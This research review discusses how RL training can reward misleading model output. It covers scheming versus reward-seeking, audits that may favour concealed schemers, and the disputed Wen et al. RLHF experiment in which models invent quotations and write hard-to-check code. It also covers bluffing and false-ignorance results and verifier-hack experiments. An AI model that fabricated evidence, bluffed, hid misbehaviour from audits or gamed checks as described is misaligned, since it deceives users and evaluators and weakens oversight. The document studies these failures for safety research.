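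A model's answer to a direct question is also weaker evidence than it seems. Greenblatt found that the models usually admitted to unfinished work when he asked, which fits loose heuristics that affect reports but not direct answers. It does not fit a strict human simulator, which would claim to have finished whenever the visible evidence would convince a person. But a broader rule of pleasing the evaluator could also produce the admission. Mallen points out that developers may score a model's account of its own mistakes separately from the original work. A model that optimizes only the score for its current answer would then gain nothing by defending an earlier false report. A schemer might also admit a minor omission to seem trustworthy.

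Mallen suggests an "honest test" to separate reward-seeking from scheming. Developers give the model real control over its own training process in an isolated container and truthfully tell it so. A model that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if developers then decide not to deploy it. A schemer should decline, because if caught, it would lose the chance to pursue its long-term goal. But the model may not believe the offer, and a fitness-seeking model that wants to be deployed would also decline.

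Poor work on hard-to-check tasks may also have causes other than deception. Mallen notes that a model might have received too little useful feedback to learn the tasks, or might not try very hard. A fitness-seeking model, by contrast, would usually guess how someone might check the work and try to do well by that standard. Unlike behavioural deception, a lack of skill should not consistently make the model's reports flattering.

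### Whether such training leads to scheming

The case that a context partition requires no scheming rests partly on simplicity. The human simulator produces one with no goal beyond answering as a person would, and separate habits can produce one without any goal. Mallen adds that training might work against scheming. A schemer has to reason that it should seek reward only as long as this serves its long-term goal. In training, seeking reward always serves that goal, so the extra reasoning never changes what the model does. That reasoning might therefore disappear, leaving a model that simply seeks reward. Greenblatt does not think the behaviour he saw reflects coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage, and he attributes it mainly to poor grading of hard-to-check tasks.

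Yet Greenblatt and Mallen also argue that the same reinforcement could later favour schemers. Greenblatt argues that training rewards models that game the scoring, while companies prefer training methods whose models behave well in use. Together these favour models that game training but don't visibly misbehave in deployment. A schemer fits this description, since it has a reason to score well in training and to look good everywhere else. Greenblatt notes that other kinds of model fit it too.

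As an invented example, suppose that out of 100 candidate models, 50 are honest, 45 have loose heuristics that sometimes mislead users, and 5 are schemers. An audit passes all the honest models, 10% of those with loose heuristics, and 80% of the schemers. On average, 58.5 models pass, of which 4.5 have loose heuristics and 4 are schemers. The audit has cut the share of bad models from 50% to about 15%, but schemers now make up 47% of the bad models instead of 10%, and a similar audit would do little to remove them. If training produces no schemers, the audit can't increase their share.

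Selection can also happen during training, if developers notice misbehaviour and train against it. Mallen describes this as a ratchet that may replace openly misbehaving models with ones that are more patient or better at hiding their misbehaviour. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers behind the vault example, is more pessimistic. In Cold Takes' *Appendices*, she expects that training ever more powerful agents on human feedback and automated rewards would eventually lead to an AI takeover, even if developers tested for unintended behaviour and trained it away. She does not consider this inevitable, because developers could switch to another approach.

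The ratchet depends on how developers remove the misbehaviour. Improving the scoring so that misleading reports no longer earn more than honest ones reduces the pressure to game training at all. Rejecting whatever looks bad in an audit, without changing the scoring, leaves that pressure in place and rewards concealment. Greenblatt and Mallen also see promise in inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that it may exploit the scoring. A model that exploits it is then following instructions, so it may learn to do so without becoming less trustworthy elsewhere. Neither expects this to work perfectly.

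Greenblatt thinks scheming is less likely with current designs, because models do not yet reason or store shared memories in forms that people cannot read. He would worry much more if developers introduced either. Mallen also considers how scheming could arise without selection by developers. A model that initially cares only about its current score could pick up a long-term goal during deployment, perhaps while working on an unusually ambitious task, and spread it to other copies of itself through shared memory.

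The more developers rely on inspection, the less Mallen's argument about unused reasoning counts against scheming. In a note to *Fitness-Seekers*, he accepts that developers' evaluations create a selection pressure separate from training rewards, and that schemers can benefit from it. If developers keep choosing models by how they behave under inspection, reasoning about how to pass inspection remains useful, so there is less reason to expect it to disappear.

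## An experiment with human raters, and the dispute over it

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training makes language models more misleading in practice by having people judge the work of two small models before and after RLHF. After training, people approved the work more often, although it was correct about as often as before. In their paper, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, they present this as an effect that standard training can produce without anyone intending it. Three other researchers then checked the code and found that the training on reading questions had left out most of the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

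### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average roughly 3,700 words. Wen and colleagues reduced each question's four answers to two, the right one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose between them and write an argument for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already settled which answer was right.

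The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems. The model had to write a Python program for each one. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests that came with the problem, 34 on average.

The models were Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming, each with about seven billion parameters. They were small for 2024 and are far behind today's leading models. Wen and colleagues first trained them to imitate examples, 531 for reading and 2,148 for programming. They then used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with one of three rewards:

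- The task-specific reward, for reading, came from a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments. The verdicts came from an earlier study of AI debate, whose judges had no time limit.
- The general reward, also for reading, came from a reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and pick the better of two models' responses.
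- The programming reward was an automatic test. A program earned 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

The programming reward was meant to imitate the judgment of a hurried person. In a pilot study, raters ran an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own on each program and avoided complicated inputs. The reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and more closely than true correctness did (0.49). A program that passes the two easy tests but fails a hard one receives the full reward, and a person might well approve it too.

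### How people judged the work

Wen and colleagues had 35 people from Upwork, a freelancing site, judge the reading answers and 10 students with Python experience judge the programs. They had started with groups of 45 and 20 and dropped people who did badly in a practice round, for instance by agreeing with whatever the model argued.

Each task had 250 questions. Raters had three minutes to judge each reading answer and could consult the passage. Most people need about a quarter of an hour to read a passage of that length, so raters could only search it for relevant parts. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. They rated their confidence that the output was correct at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. Correct verdicts earned them more money. They did not know which version of the model had produced an output,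 and nobody judged the same question twice.

### More approval without more correct work

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Correctness | little change | down 1.8 points, to about 50% | little change |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
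| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The error rate counts all mistaken verdicts, including rejections of correct work. The false positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Each question in the reading task had only one wrong answer, so both versions of the model chose the same one. The difference in the false positive rate must therefore come from how they argued for it.

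For the general reward, the published figures are enough to work out where the extra approval came from. Approved outputs are either right or wrong, and errors are either wrong outputs that raters approved or right ones that they rejected. It follows that

share wrong and approved = (approval + error rate − correctness) / 2.

Putting in the changes gives a rise of (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points in wrong but approved answers, almost as large as the 9.4-point rise in approval overall. If correctness had stayed the same in the other two settings, wrong but approved outputs would have risen by about 11 points with the task-specific reward and 14 points in programming. With the task-specific reward, that is more than the whole rise in approval, so raters must also have approved fewer right answers.

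The reading raters were poor judges from the start, with error rates of 41% to 43%, compared with 50% for guessing between two answers. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, their error rate rose above 50%. They also became more confident in their mistakes, giving more wrong answers a confidence of 100%. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly in ratings of 75% confidence, perhaps because the raters knew how hard the problems were.

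Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate on the two versions to check whether a few gullible raters had produced the result. Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. The p-values were 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, so the programming result, which came from ten raters, only just meets the usual threshold of 0.05. Less effort doesn't explain the errors either. Reading raters used their full three minutes for both versions, and programming raters spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

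Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness, rewarding the reading model only for the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. On 160 of the 250 questions, correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that flaws in the reward caused much of the effect. In reading, however, the perfect reward didn't depend on the argument, so training didn't encourage persuasive ones, and raters often found the arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure". The programming comparison is cleaner because the rewards differed only in how many tests a program had to pass. After the programming model was trained this way, raters became more confident in their verdicts on its programs, and their confidence matched the truth better.

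### How wrong answers got through

Wen and colleagues used the raters' explanations of their verdicts to find out what had convinced them. The reading model had invented evidence even before RLHF, but some of it was nonsense or had nothing to do with the answer. After RLHF, the invented evidence was more convincing. When asked about the funding of open-access journals, the earlier version gave a general argument about costs. The later version supplied quotations full of economic statistics, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

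The later arguments were also more consistent. An early argument might start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other, which a rater could spot without opening the passage. Some later arguments quoted real fragments of the passage out of context, which made them harder to dismiss because a rater who looked up the quotes would find them.

In programming, the model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote before RLHF. After RLHF, some passed all three to five of the rater's tests, although training had not used those tests. The programs also became harder to read, with more complicated branching and fewer helper functions (small named pieces that a reader can check separately), so raters had to rely more on their tests. They also contained fewer of the obvious faults that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

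Some of the later programs fooled people despite being worse than the earlier ones. In one pair, the earlier program passed 58.3% of the official tests and the rater caught the mistake, while the later one passed only 26.8% and was accepted as correct. In another pair, the later program was also wrongly accepted, but its score had risen from 34.2% to 44.7%. The headline figures don't count this kind of partial improvement, because a program had to pass every test to be considered correct. Some wrong programs may have been harder to catch simply because they contained fewer errors.

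### A detector that found nothing

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading outputs by examining the model's internal activity. An earlier team had built a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to catch a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared. The probe scored 99.3% on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% means it ranks every bad output above every good one.

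The earlier team built the probe by recording the model's activity on two short exchanges that differed only in whether the assistant said it was a helpful AI. The difference between the recordings gave a direction, and the probe measured how far the model's activity on new outputs lay along it. Wen and colleagues replaced this measure with a small neural network. Their version worked well on the sleeper agent, but even the best of the many settings they tried did little better than chance on the model they had trained with RLHF.

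A sleeper agent has two modes and a trigger that switches between them, so a probe can look for the difference between the modes. A model that has learned to write convincingly may write the same way whether it is right or wrong, and may not represent its wrong answers as wrong. The probe's failure is therefore consistent with behavioural deception, but it is weak evidence because a probe built from two sentences about helpfulness could fail for many other reasons. The later section on better checking covers newer probes.

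### Only hard tasks

All of these results compare the same model before and after training, on work that raters found hard to check. The paper does not compare easy questions with hard ones, or raters who had little time with raters who had plenty. Its analysis of effort shows only that raters tried equally hard with both versions. Wen and colleagues list the lack of raters with different abilities as a limitation.

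The experiment can't show whether the models deceive only in the raters' blind spots. The researchers could have tested this by asking the same models about passages short enough for a rater to read in full. Comparing the reading and programming results can't replace that test, because the two tasks used different models, rewards and raters.

### What the training left out

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which appeared first online in December 2025 and then as a blog post at ICLR 2026. They doubt that the experiment shows how often standard RLHF, in which hired annotators give the feedback, rewards misleading people. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback can do so, and they accept that it has in products trained on users' feedback, which a later section covers.

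They had planned to extend the work with AI feedback, and first reran the code for the reading task with the general reward. As in the original work, the training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained models gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The pre-reinforcement-learning model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

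Chandna and colleagues found a likely cause in the code. Before giving a story to the model, the software cut it to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough to answer the questions about them, and it judged that about 86 to 88% did not. GPT-4o could be wrong about some stories, but it was probably a reasonable judge, because it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

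The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the story, so an invented quotation could score as well as a real one. The reading model could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models could not detect when it had. The reading model could still get higher rewards by making its arguments sound better, for example by inventing evidence.

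The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the human judges in the earlier debate study had not had access to the full story either. But those judges could either question the model or watch two sides argue, depending on the setting, and a tool marked whether each quotation appeared in the story. Without this help, judges can go only by how plausible an argument sounds.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the paper never mentions these conditions. An appendix does list the reward models' inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the model's own input, although the model received the beginning of it. A reader could therefore hardly have worked out how much of the passage each model received.

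The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The software cut off the problem description in about 30 to 35% of cases, and programs could be no longer than 384 tokens, which is too short for some of the reference solutions. Such a limit favors compact code, which could explain part of the loss of readability. But in the December version of the critique, the three researchers write that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

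### Training again with the whole story

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the reading experiment that used the general reward. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens, so they switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which can take in about 128,000. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, whereas in the original it chose first and argued afterwards. They gave the reward model new instructions to judge whether the answer was correct, with an explanation of the markings that showed which quotations matched the story word for word.

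In another run, they kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. This was an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to find out what it contributes.

| Run | Text the model received | Text the reward model received | Model and instructions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Beginning of the story | None | Old | About 52% to 50% |
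| Repaired | Full story | Full story | New | 49% to 72% |
| Ablation | Beginning of the story | None | New | Stayed close to chance |

With the full story, the reward and accuracy rose together. Part of the gain may come from learning the answer format. The published training curve starts at 36%, which is worse than guessing, and early in training the model sometimes ran out of space before stating an answer. Still, the final accuracy of around 70% is well above chance.

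The ablation makes the result harder to interpret. Accuracy barely improved, as one would expect if the model could seldom find the answer. But the reward hacking also disappeared, even though the reward model had the same blind spot as in the original experiment. Unless this was chance, either the newer model or the new instructions must have made the difference, and Chandna and colleagues did not test the two separately. In their summary, they attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, which their own ablation doesn't support.

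Chandna and colleagues' definition of reward hacking also matters, because it required accuracy to fall as the reward rose. Accuracy originally fell by only 1.8 points, from a level already close to chance. If accuracy stays at chance while the reward rises, a model may still be learning to sound convincing, which is the effect Wen and colleagues measured with people. Chandna and colleagues ran no human study, so we don't know whether the arguments from the ablation would have misled anyone.

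They also did not test the other two settings. They expect the same problems with the task-specific reward, since that reward model was never given the stories, even when it was trained to predict people's verdicts. They did not retrain the programming model. Each corrected run on the reading task took about three days on eight A100 processors, and their academic budget allowed only one run at a time.

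### Whether the deception was unintended

The December version of the critique includes a reply from the original authors that the ICLR version omits. They wrote that they had deliberately built flaws into the rewards to simulate weak supervision, but had not intended the model to deceive people. They said they had not prompted it to mislead, trained it on misleading examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that many ordinary training rewards can be exploited, and that using one does not make the resulting misbehaviour intentional.

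They also defended the set-up as realistic. Popular reinforcement learning software often shortens inputs. Leading AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but many others cannot. Withholding the story from the reward model was meant to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They accepted that intention is a matter of degree and that others might draw the line elsewhere.

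The reply is convincing about what the researchers wanted, but it doesn't fit well with the paper's description of the experiment. The paper contrasts its approach with earlier work that used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked", and says it studies "standard, innocuous practices". The reply calls the same experiment a model organism, meaning a system that researchers deliberately build to have a problem so they can study it. Model organisms are useful, but they can't show how often the problem arises elsewhere.

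The comparison with busy people also has limits. Someone with three minutes can at least look up a quotation, whereas these reward models had no text to search. And shortening the model's own copy of the story prevents it from learning the answer, which doesn't simulate a weak evaluator. Many companies may well shorten long inputs, but a developer who discovered that this had made most of the training questions unanswerable would presumably fix the problem.

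The invented evidence counts as behavioural deception whether the model knew the answer and argued for the other one, or had to guess and made its guess sound well supported. On most of the reading questions it was probably guessing, so training taught it to bluff but gave it little opportunity to hide a truth it knew.

### What survives

Nobody in the dispute has challenged the raters' verdicts. Models that had learned to satisfy a flawed automatic scorer also became better at convincing people who were not involved in the training. This is the experiment's best evidence that blind spots can cause misleading output to be rewarded, because it shows that what satisfies a scorer can also convince people.

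How far this applies to standard training is much less certain. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim about what caused a model's behaviour needs more support than a claim about how the model behaved, including experiments that rule out simpler explanations. Their paper doesn't discuss this experiment, and Fluri, who co-wrote it, is also one of the experiment's critics, but the distinction is useful here. The human study supports the claim that these particular models became more misleading. Blaming ordinary RLHF would require ruling out the missing text as the cause, and the repaired run suggests that the missing text mattered a great deal on the reading task.

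The programming result has held up better. The training reward judged answers much as the human raters did, and the model received most problem descriptions in full. When the model was trained on all the tests, false positives rose much less, which suggests that the weak test was a cause. But the result comes from ten raters and has a borderline p-value, and nobody has repeated the experiment without the length limits.

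The repaired reading run fits the theory that misleading output is rewarded only where the evaluator cannot catch it. The repaired run and the ablation used the same model and instructions, and accuracy improved substantially only when both the model and the reward model had the full story. But the model got the full text when its evaluator did, so accuracy may have risen simply because the model could read the story. For this reason, and because reward hacking disappeared in the ablation, the run is weak evidence about how better checking affects honesty.

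Better accuracy would not prove that the remaining wrong answers had become less persuasive. Suppose that raters accepted 70% of wrong answers, as they did after the original training with the general reward. Accepted wrong answers would make up about 35% of all outputs at 50% accuracy, but only about 20% at 72% accuracy. Raters would be misled less often, even though the wrong answers were just as convincing as before.

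A more direct test, which neither team ran, would give the full story to the model and withhold it from the reward model. The model could then find the right answer but its evaluator could not confirm it, as the theory describes. If the model still learned to invent evidence, its own lack of information could not explain this. If it became more accurate anyway, that would suggest that honest answers can do well even with an evaluator that cannot check them.

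## Training experiments with a checker that cannot confirm one answer

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, came close to directly testing a model that can find answers its evaluator cannot confirm. They asked small language models whether a short Python function was correct. A model could answer BUGGY and give a counterexample, an input on which the function goes wrong. A checking program could confirm the counterexample by running the function on it. The model could also answer CORRECT, which no test can confirm, because a function that passes every test may still fail on an untested input.

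The reward was r for a working counterexample, b for answering CORRECT whether or not that was true, and zero for anything else. Calling a buggy function correct was therefore a bluff that guaranteed b, while offering a counterexample risked earning nothing.

One function was supposed to find the nth term of an arithmetic progression, but it used n − 2 where it should have used n − 1. For the fifth term of 1, 3, 5 and so on, it returned 7 instead of 9. Before reinforcement learning, the model's default answer for this function was CORRECT, but three of eight sampled answers contained a working counterexample, so training could have reinforced either answer.

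### When trying pays better than bluffing

The experiments used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same prompt, eight in this case. It then raises the probability of answers whose reward was above the group's average.

Suppose that k of the n answers about a buggy function are bluffs and the rest are attempts, and that an attempt works with probability p. An attempt then earns pr on average, so the group's average reward is

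(k × b + (n − k) × pr) / n.

Subtracting this from what each kind of answer earns gives

- for a bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)
- for an attempt: k/n × (pr − b).

The mix of answers changes the size of the push but not its direction. Training favours attempts whenever pr is greater than b, which Bottman and Oblomkov write as

pr/b > 1.

This is like the earlier break-even calculation, but it depends on the model's chance of proving the honest answer instead of the evaluator's chance of catching the false one.

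For one of the models, a three-billion-parameter code model, p was 0.735 before reinforcement learning. With b set to 0.3, r had to exceed 0.3/0.735, or about 0.41, for an attempt to be worth more than a bluff. When Bottman and Oblomkov set r to 0.388, an attempt was worth 0.285 on average, slightly less than a bluff. The model called 66% of buggy functions buggy before this training and 0% after 20 steps.

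No study with human raters could set rewards this exactly, because nobody decides in advance how much reward a model should get when a rater approves a false claim. Bottman and Oblomkov could change one reward and keep everything else the same. They also knew which functions were buggy, because they had inserted the bugs.

### The pull from correct functions

Half of the functions in training were correct. For those, CORRECT is the right answer and training reinforces it. The same network judges both kinds of function, so this also makes it more likely to call buggy ones correct. With this pull included, a training step makes the model more honest about buggy functions when

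p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o × c) / (W_t × b).

The new terms depend on h, the probability that the model answers BUGGY for a given function. A group in which all eight answers agree contains no comparison between the two answers, so a function affects the choice between them only while the model still gives both. Each function is therefore weighted by h(1 − h), which is 1/4 when the model is equally likely to give either answer and close to 0 when it almost always gives the same one. W_t is the sum of these weights over the buggy functions, W_o is the sum over the correct ones, and p̃ is the success rate of attempts averaged with the same weights.

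The term c is how much more reward the right answer gets than the wrong one on correct functions. In the code task, it equals b. The term s measures how far an update on a correct function moves the model's answer on buggy ones, relative to an update on another buggy function. It would be 0 if the model adjusted its answers to the two kinds separately, and 1 if every update moved all its answers equally.

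Bottman and Oblomkov measured s from the coding model's gradients before reinforcement learning and got 0.89. The ratio W_o/W_t was 1.04, so κ was about 0.92. With p̃ at 0.67, honesty would rise from the first step only if r exceeded roughly 2.9b. This corresponds to a pr/b of about 2.1, roughly twice what the simple condition requires.

The pull is strongest early on. Once the model reliably calls correct functions correct, W_o shrinks, κ falls towards zero and the simple condition takes over. Between the two thresholds, a run should therefore get worse before it gets better. The full condition rests on approximations, because it treats each step as very small and replaces the many influences between functions with averages. But it predicted the pattern in the code runs well:

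| Training of the coding model | Buggy functions called buggy after 10 steps | Buggy functions called buggy at the end | Correct functions called correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| pr/b = 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| pr/b = 1.25 | 26% | 39% | 97% |
| pr/b = 2 | 51% | 74% | 79% |
| pr/b = 3 | 87% | 93% | 45% |
| pr/b = 1.25, buggy functions only | 92% | 100% | 0% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model called 66% of buggy functions buggy and 80% of correct ones correct. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy functions it called buggy fell to 0% by step 30 and was still recovering at step 100, so someone who stopped that run early would have concluded that the reward had failed.

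In the last row, Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct functions from training, which makes κ zero. The dip disappeared, as the full condition predicts. But training no longer constrained the model's answers on correct functions, and within 30 steps it was calling every function buggy.

### Paying too much for the honest answer

A higher r can do harm, although the simple condition suggests it can only help. At pr/b = 3, the push towards BUGGY on buggy functions carried over to correct ones, and the coding model ended up calling more than half of those buggy. A second model, Phi-3.5-mini, called only 52% of correct functions correct, down from 74%. For both models, the measured influences put the ceiling on pr/b at about 2.15 to 2.2. That is barely above the ratio at which honesty rises from the start of training, so almost no value of r avoids both the early dip in honesty and the errors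 on correct functions.

Bottman and Oblomkov define honesty as the share of buggy functions that the model reports as buggy. The model in the last row of the table scores perfectly on this measure, but it also reports every correct function as buggy. Anyone who raises the reward for admitting problems should therefore also measure how often the model reports problems that don't exist.

### What a real check adds

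The second setting uses logic puzzles in Datalog, a simple language of facts and rules. The model has to say whether a goal follows from the facts and rules it is given. It can support DERIVABLE with a proof and UNDERIVABLE with a complete list of what does follow. Both answers can therefore be checked, but Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately gave DERIVABLE a reward of 0.6 even without a valid proof, so that it served the same role as CORRECT. When they rewarded only valid proofs and lists, the models stayed at least 90% honest throughout.

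They used these puzzles to test whether checking does more than set the average reward. In a control condition called the lottery, the model received a reward of r at random for answering UNDERIVABLE on an underivable puzzle. The probability equaled the model's initial success rate, so the lottery and the checked reward had the same expected value at first. But the lottery did not reward a valid list more than an invalid one.

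At pr/b = 0.95, just below the threshold, all four runs trained with the checked reward fell to between 6% and 48% honest, then recovered and ended between 68% and 85%. All four runs trained with the lottery reward ended at 1% or below. The checked runs recovered because the model got better at producing valid lists. Its success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the current value of pr/b above 1. Very little of the rise came from the model avoiding hard puzzles.

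Below the threshold, training makes attempts rarer, and the checker can reward only the attempts that the model still makes. The race in the title is whether the model improves enough for trying to earn more reward on average than bluffing before its attempts die out. If it doesn't, it keeps bluffing. Real checking gives the model only a little leeway below the threshold. At a ratio of 0.93, one of two checked runs recovered within 100 steps, and at 0.80 none did.

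Before running the experiment on harder puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov recorded a forecast that each of three checked runs had a 4% to 13% chance of being at least 60% honest after 160 steps. None was, although all three ended much more honest than the lottery runs.

Given this race, developers could start with a large reward for honest answers that pass the check, then reduce it once the model has improved enough for the current value of pr/b to stay above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on the harder puzzles, with a final r/b of 1.39. Models trained at that ratio from the start ended between 20% and 47% honest. A model first trained with rewards only for valid answers ended between 78% and 82% honest in three runs.

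That model had also trained for 200 extra steps, but a test on the easier puzzles suggests that extra steps alone do not explain the benefit. In that test, one model's generous first phase used the checker and another's used the lottery. After the cut, the model that started with the checker stayed at least 89% honest, while the one that started with the lottery fell to 29% before recovering to 83%. Each version of the test was run only once.

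### False claims of ignorance

In the third setting, grade-school arithmetic, the roles are different. The unchecked answer is "I don't know", and the attempt is a numerical answer that the checker compares with the right one. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ. Adding λ to every payment doesn't affect GRPO, and it turns this into the same problem with b = λ and r = 1 + λ. Answering then pays better than abstaining when

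λ < p / (1 − p).

The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, which puts the threshold at a penalty of 2.34. At four times that penalty, it said "I don't know" to at least 99% of new problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts. At 1.25 times the threshold, it still answered 94% of them, because its accuracy improved enough to make answering worth the risk.

Penalizing wrong answers is a common way to discourage guessing, but here too large a penalty trained the model to say "I don't know" about problems it could solve. That answer usually sounds honest, but in this case it misleads people by understating what the model can do, whereas the coding agent misleads them by exaggerating its success. The result also shows that the model didn't decide problem by problem. The penalty made answering worse on average than saying "I don't know", so the model stopped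 answering even when it was almost certain to be right.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested seven combinations of task and starting model across the code, logic and arithmetic settings. No run above pr/b = 1 ended in collapse, which they define as 20% honesty or less. Some code runs above 1 ended neither collapsed nor clearly honest.

### Whether the model can still tell

A model that answers DERIVABLE to everything may have lost the ability to tell the puzzles apart, or it may still have that ability but no longer report the difference. To find out, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to the model's internal activity before reinforcement learning, when the probe classified 99% of the easier puzzles correctly. They then applied it, unchanged, to ten models whose honesty had collapsed. Given a random derivable puzzle and a random underivable one, the probe still ranked them correctly 92% to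 99% of the time.

So the models had not lost the distinction. The human-rater experiment could not show as clearly that a model gives misleading output despite having the relevant knowledge, because its reading model probably had to guess most of the answers. The probe in that experiment found nothing, but it tested for a general signature of bad behaviour, whereas this one tested for the exact distinction the models had stopped reporting.

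However, the probe's scores shifted. With its original cut-off, it classified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, much as the models now did in their answers. The result shows that the models still represented the two kinds of puzzle differently. It is weaker evidence that they internally represented the underivable puzzles as underivable while answering that they were derivable.

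### How far the threshold carries over

The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps. Each code result comes from one run, and the code runs show only that the threshold lies between 0.95 and 2. Much GRPO software also divides each group's results by their spread, which would move the threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that the threshold for one of the logic models would fall to about r = b, but they did not train a model this way.

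The larger limitation is that the reward was deliberately designed to give credit for bluffing. Every buggy function in the code task failed at least one hidden test, but the reward didn't use those tests, so each function stands in for a bug that real tests would miss. If tests instead caught half of the bugs and the model couldn't predict which half, a bluff would be worth 0.5b on average, and by the simple condition r would need to exceed only 0.68b. If the model could predict which bugs the tests would miss, bluffing about those would still be worth the full b.

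The experiments do not include that mixture of well-checked and poorly checked bugs, so they do not show whether bluffing would stay confined to the poorly checked ones. The high values of s show that, at the start, these models could hardly change their answers on one kind of function without changing them on the other.

### When a wrong answer pays exactly as much as a right one

Bluffing prevails in these experiments when it earns more reward than trying. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) removed that advantage in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a model on the results of automatic checks. The checker in their experiments accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which they call hacks, and both earn a reward of 1.

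Moya and colleagues had a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits of the result. Each prompt included a hint that ended in the right two digits but was wrong before that, so copying the hint passed the check. They first trained the model on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong answers that the checker would accept, and 40% were answers that it would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. On new prompts, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

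The reward gave the model no reason to prefer either copying or correct answers. Moya and colleagues analyse a small example that shows how training can still favour one of them. Suppose there is one prompt with three possible answers, and the model can adjust the probability of each directly. The checker accepts the correct answer and the hack, and rejects the third. The push on an accepted answer is its current probability multiplied by the probability of the rejected answer. If the correct answer has probability 0.3, the hack 0.4 and the rejected answer 0.3, the correct answer gets a push of 0.09 and the hack gets 0.12, so the hack's lead grows.

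They call this effect hack bias. They call a second effect leakage, and it comes from shared weights. An update that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones can also make hacks more likely than correct ones. Leakage can also work against hacks, and whether the share of hacks grows depends on the sum of the two effects. In the digit task, the examples contained as many correct answers as hacks, so hacks had no obvious head start. Copying a hint is presumably easier for such a small model than applying the rules, much as hovering may have been easier for the robot hand to find than grasping.

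In simpler simulations, Moya and colleagues set the share of accepted answers that were hacks at the start. At 10%, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The same flawed checker can therefore raise or lower correctness, depending on what the model already tends to do.

In the study with human raters, a persuasive wrong answer might have earned more reward than a plainly argued right one. Here the two answers earn the same reward by construction, so a higher reward for the wrong answer cannot explain the result.

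Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect hacks in general from the training record alone, even with access to every prompt, answer, reward and gradient. Their argument compares two cases with the same checker. In one, everything the checker accepts is correct, and in the other, some of it is wrong. The checker gives the same rewards in both cases, so the model receives the same updates and produces the same answers. Any test based only on the record must therefore give the same result in both. The proof does not cover someone who knows more about the task than the checker does, and a person who read the digit sequences would soon notice the problem.

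Their remedy uses that kind of knowledge. An audit reveals whether an accepted answer is correct, and an extra term in the update makes the audited hacks less likely. They adjust this term to avoid slowing the growth in acceptance, so probability taken from hacks goes to correct answers. Correctness reached 97.2% with audits of every accepted answer and 95.2% with audits of a random quarter.

These numbers come from a very small model that had already practised the hack, and every prompt contained the means to repeat it. The audits were also always right. The experiment shows that a tie in reward can be enough for hacks to take over, but not how often this would happen in ordinary training.

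### Rewarding belief alone

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded models for changing what another model believed, whereas the model in the code and digit tasks exploits a mechanical check. They used 1,221 criminal trials from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The model in training played the prosecutor and received a file of evidence. A second language model played a juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three rounds of argument. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the only reward was the rise in that probability.

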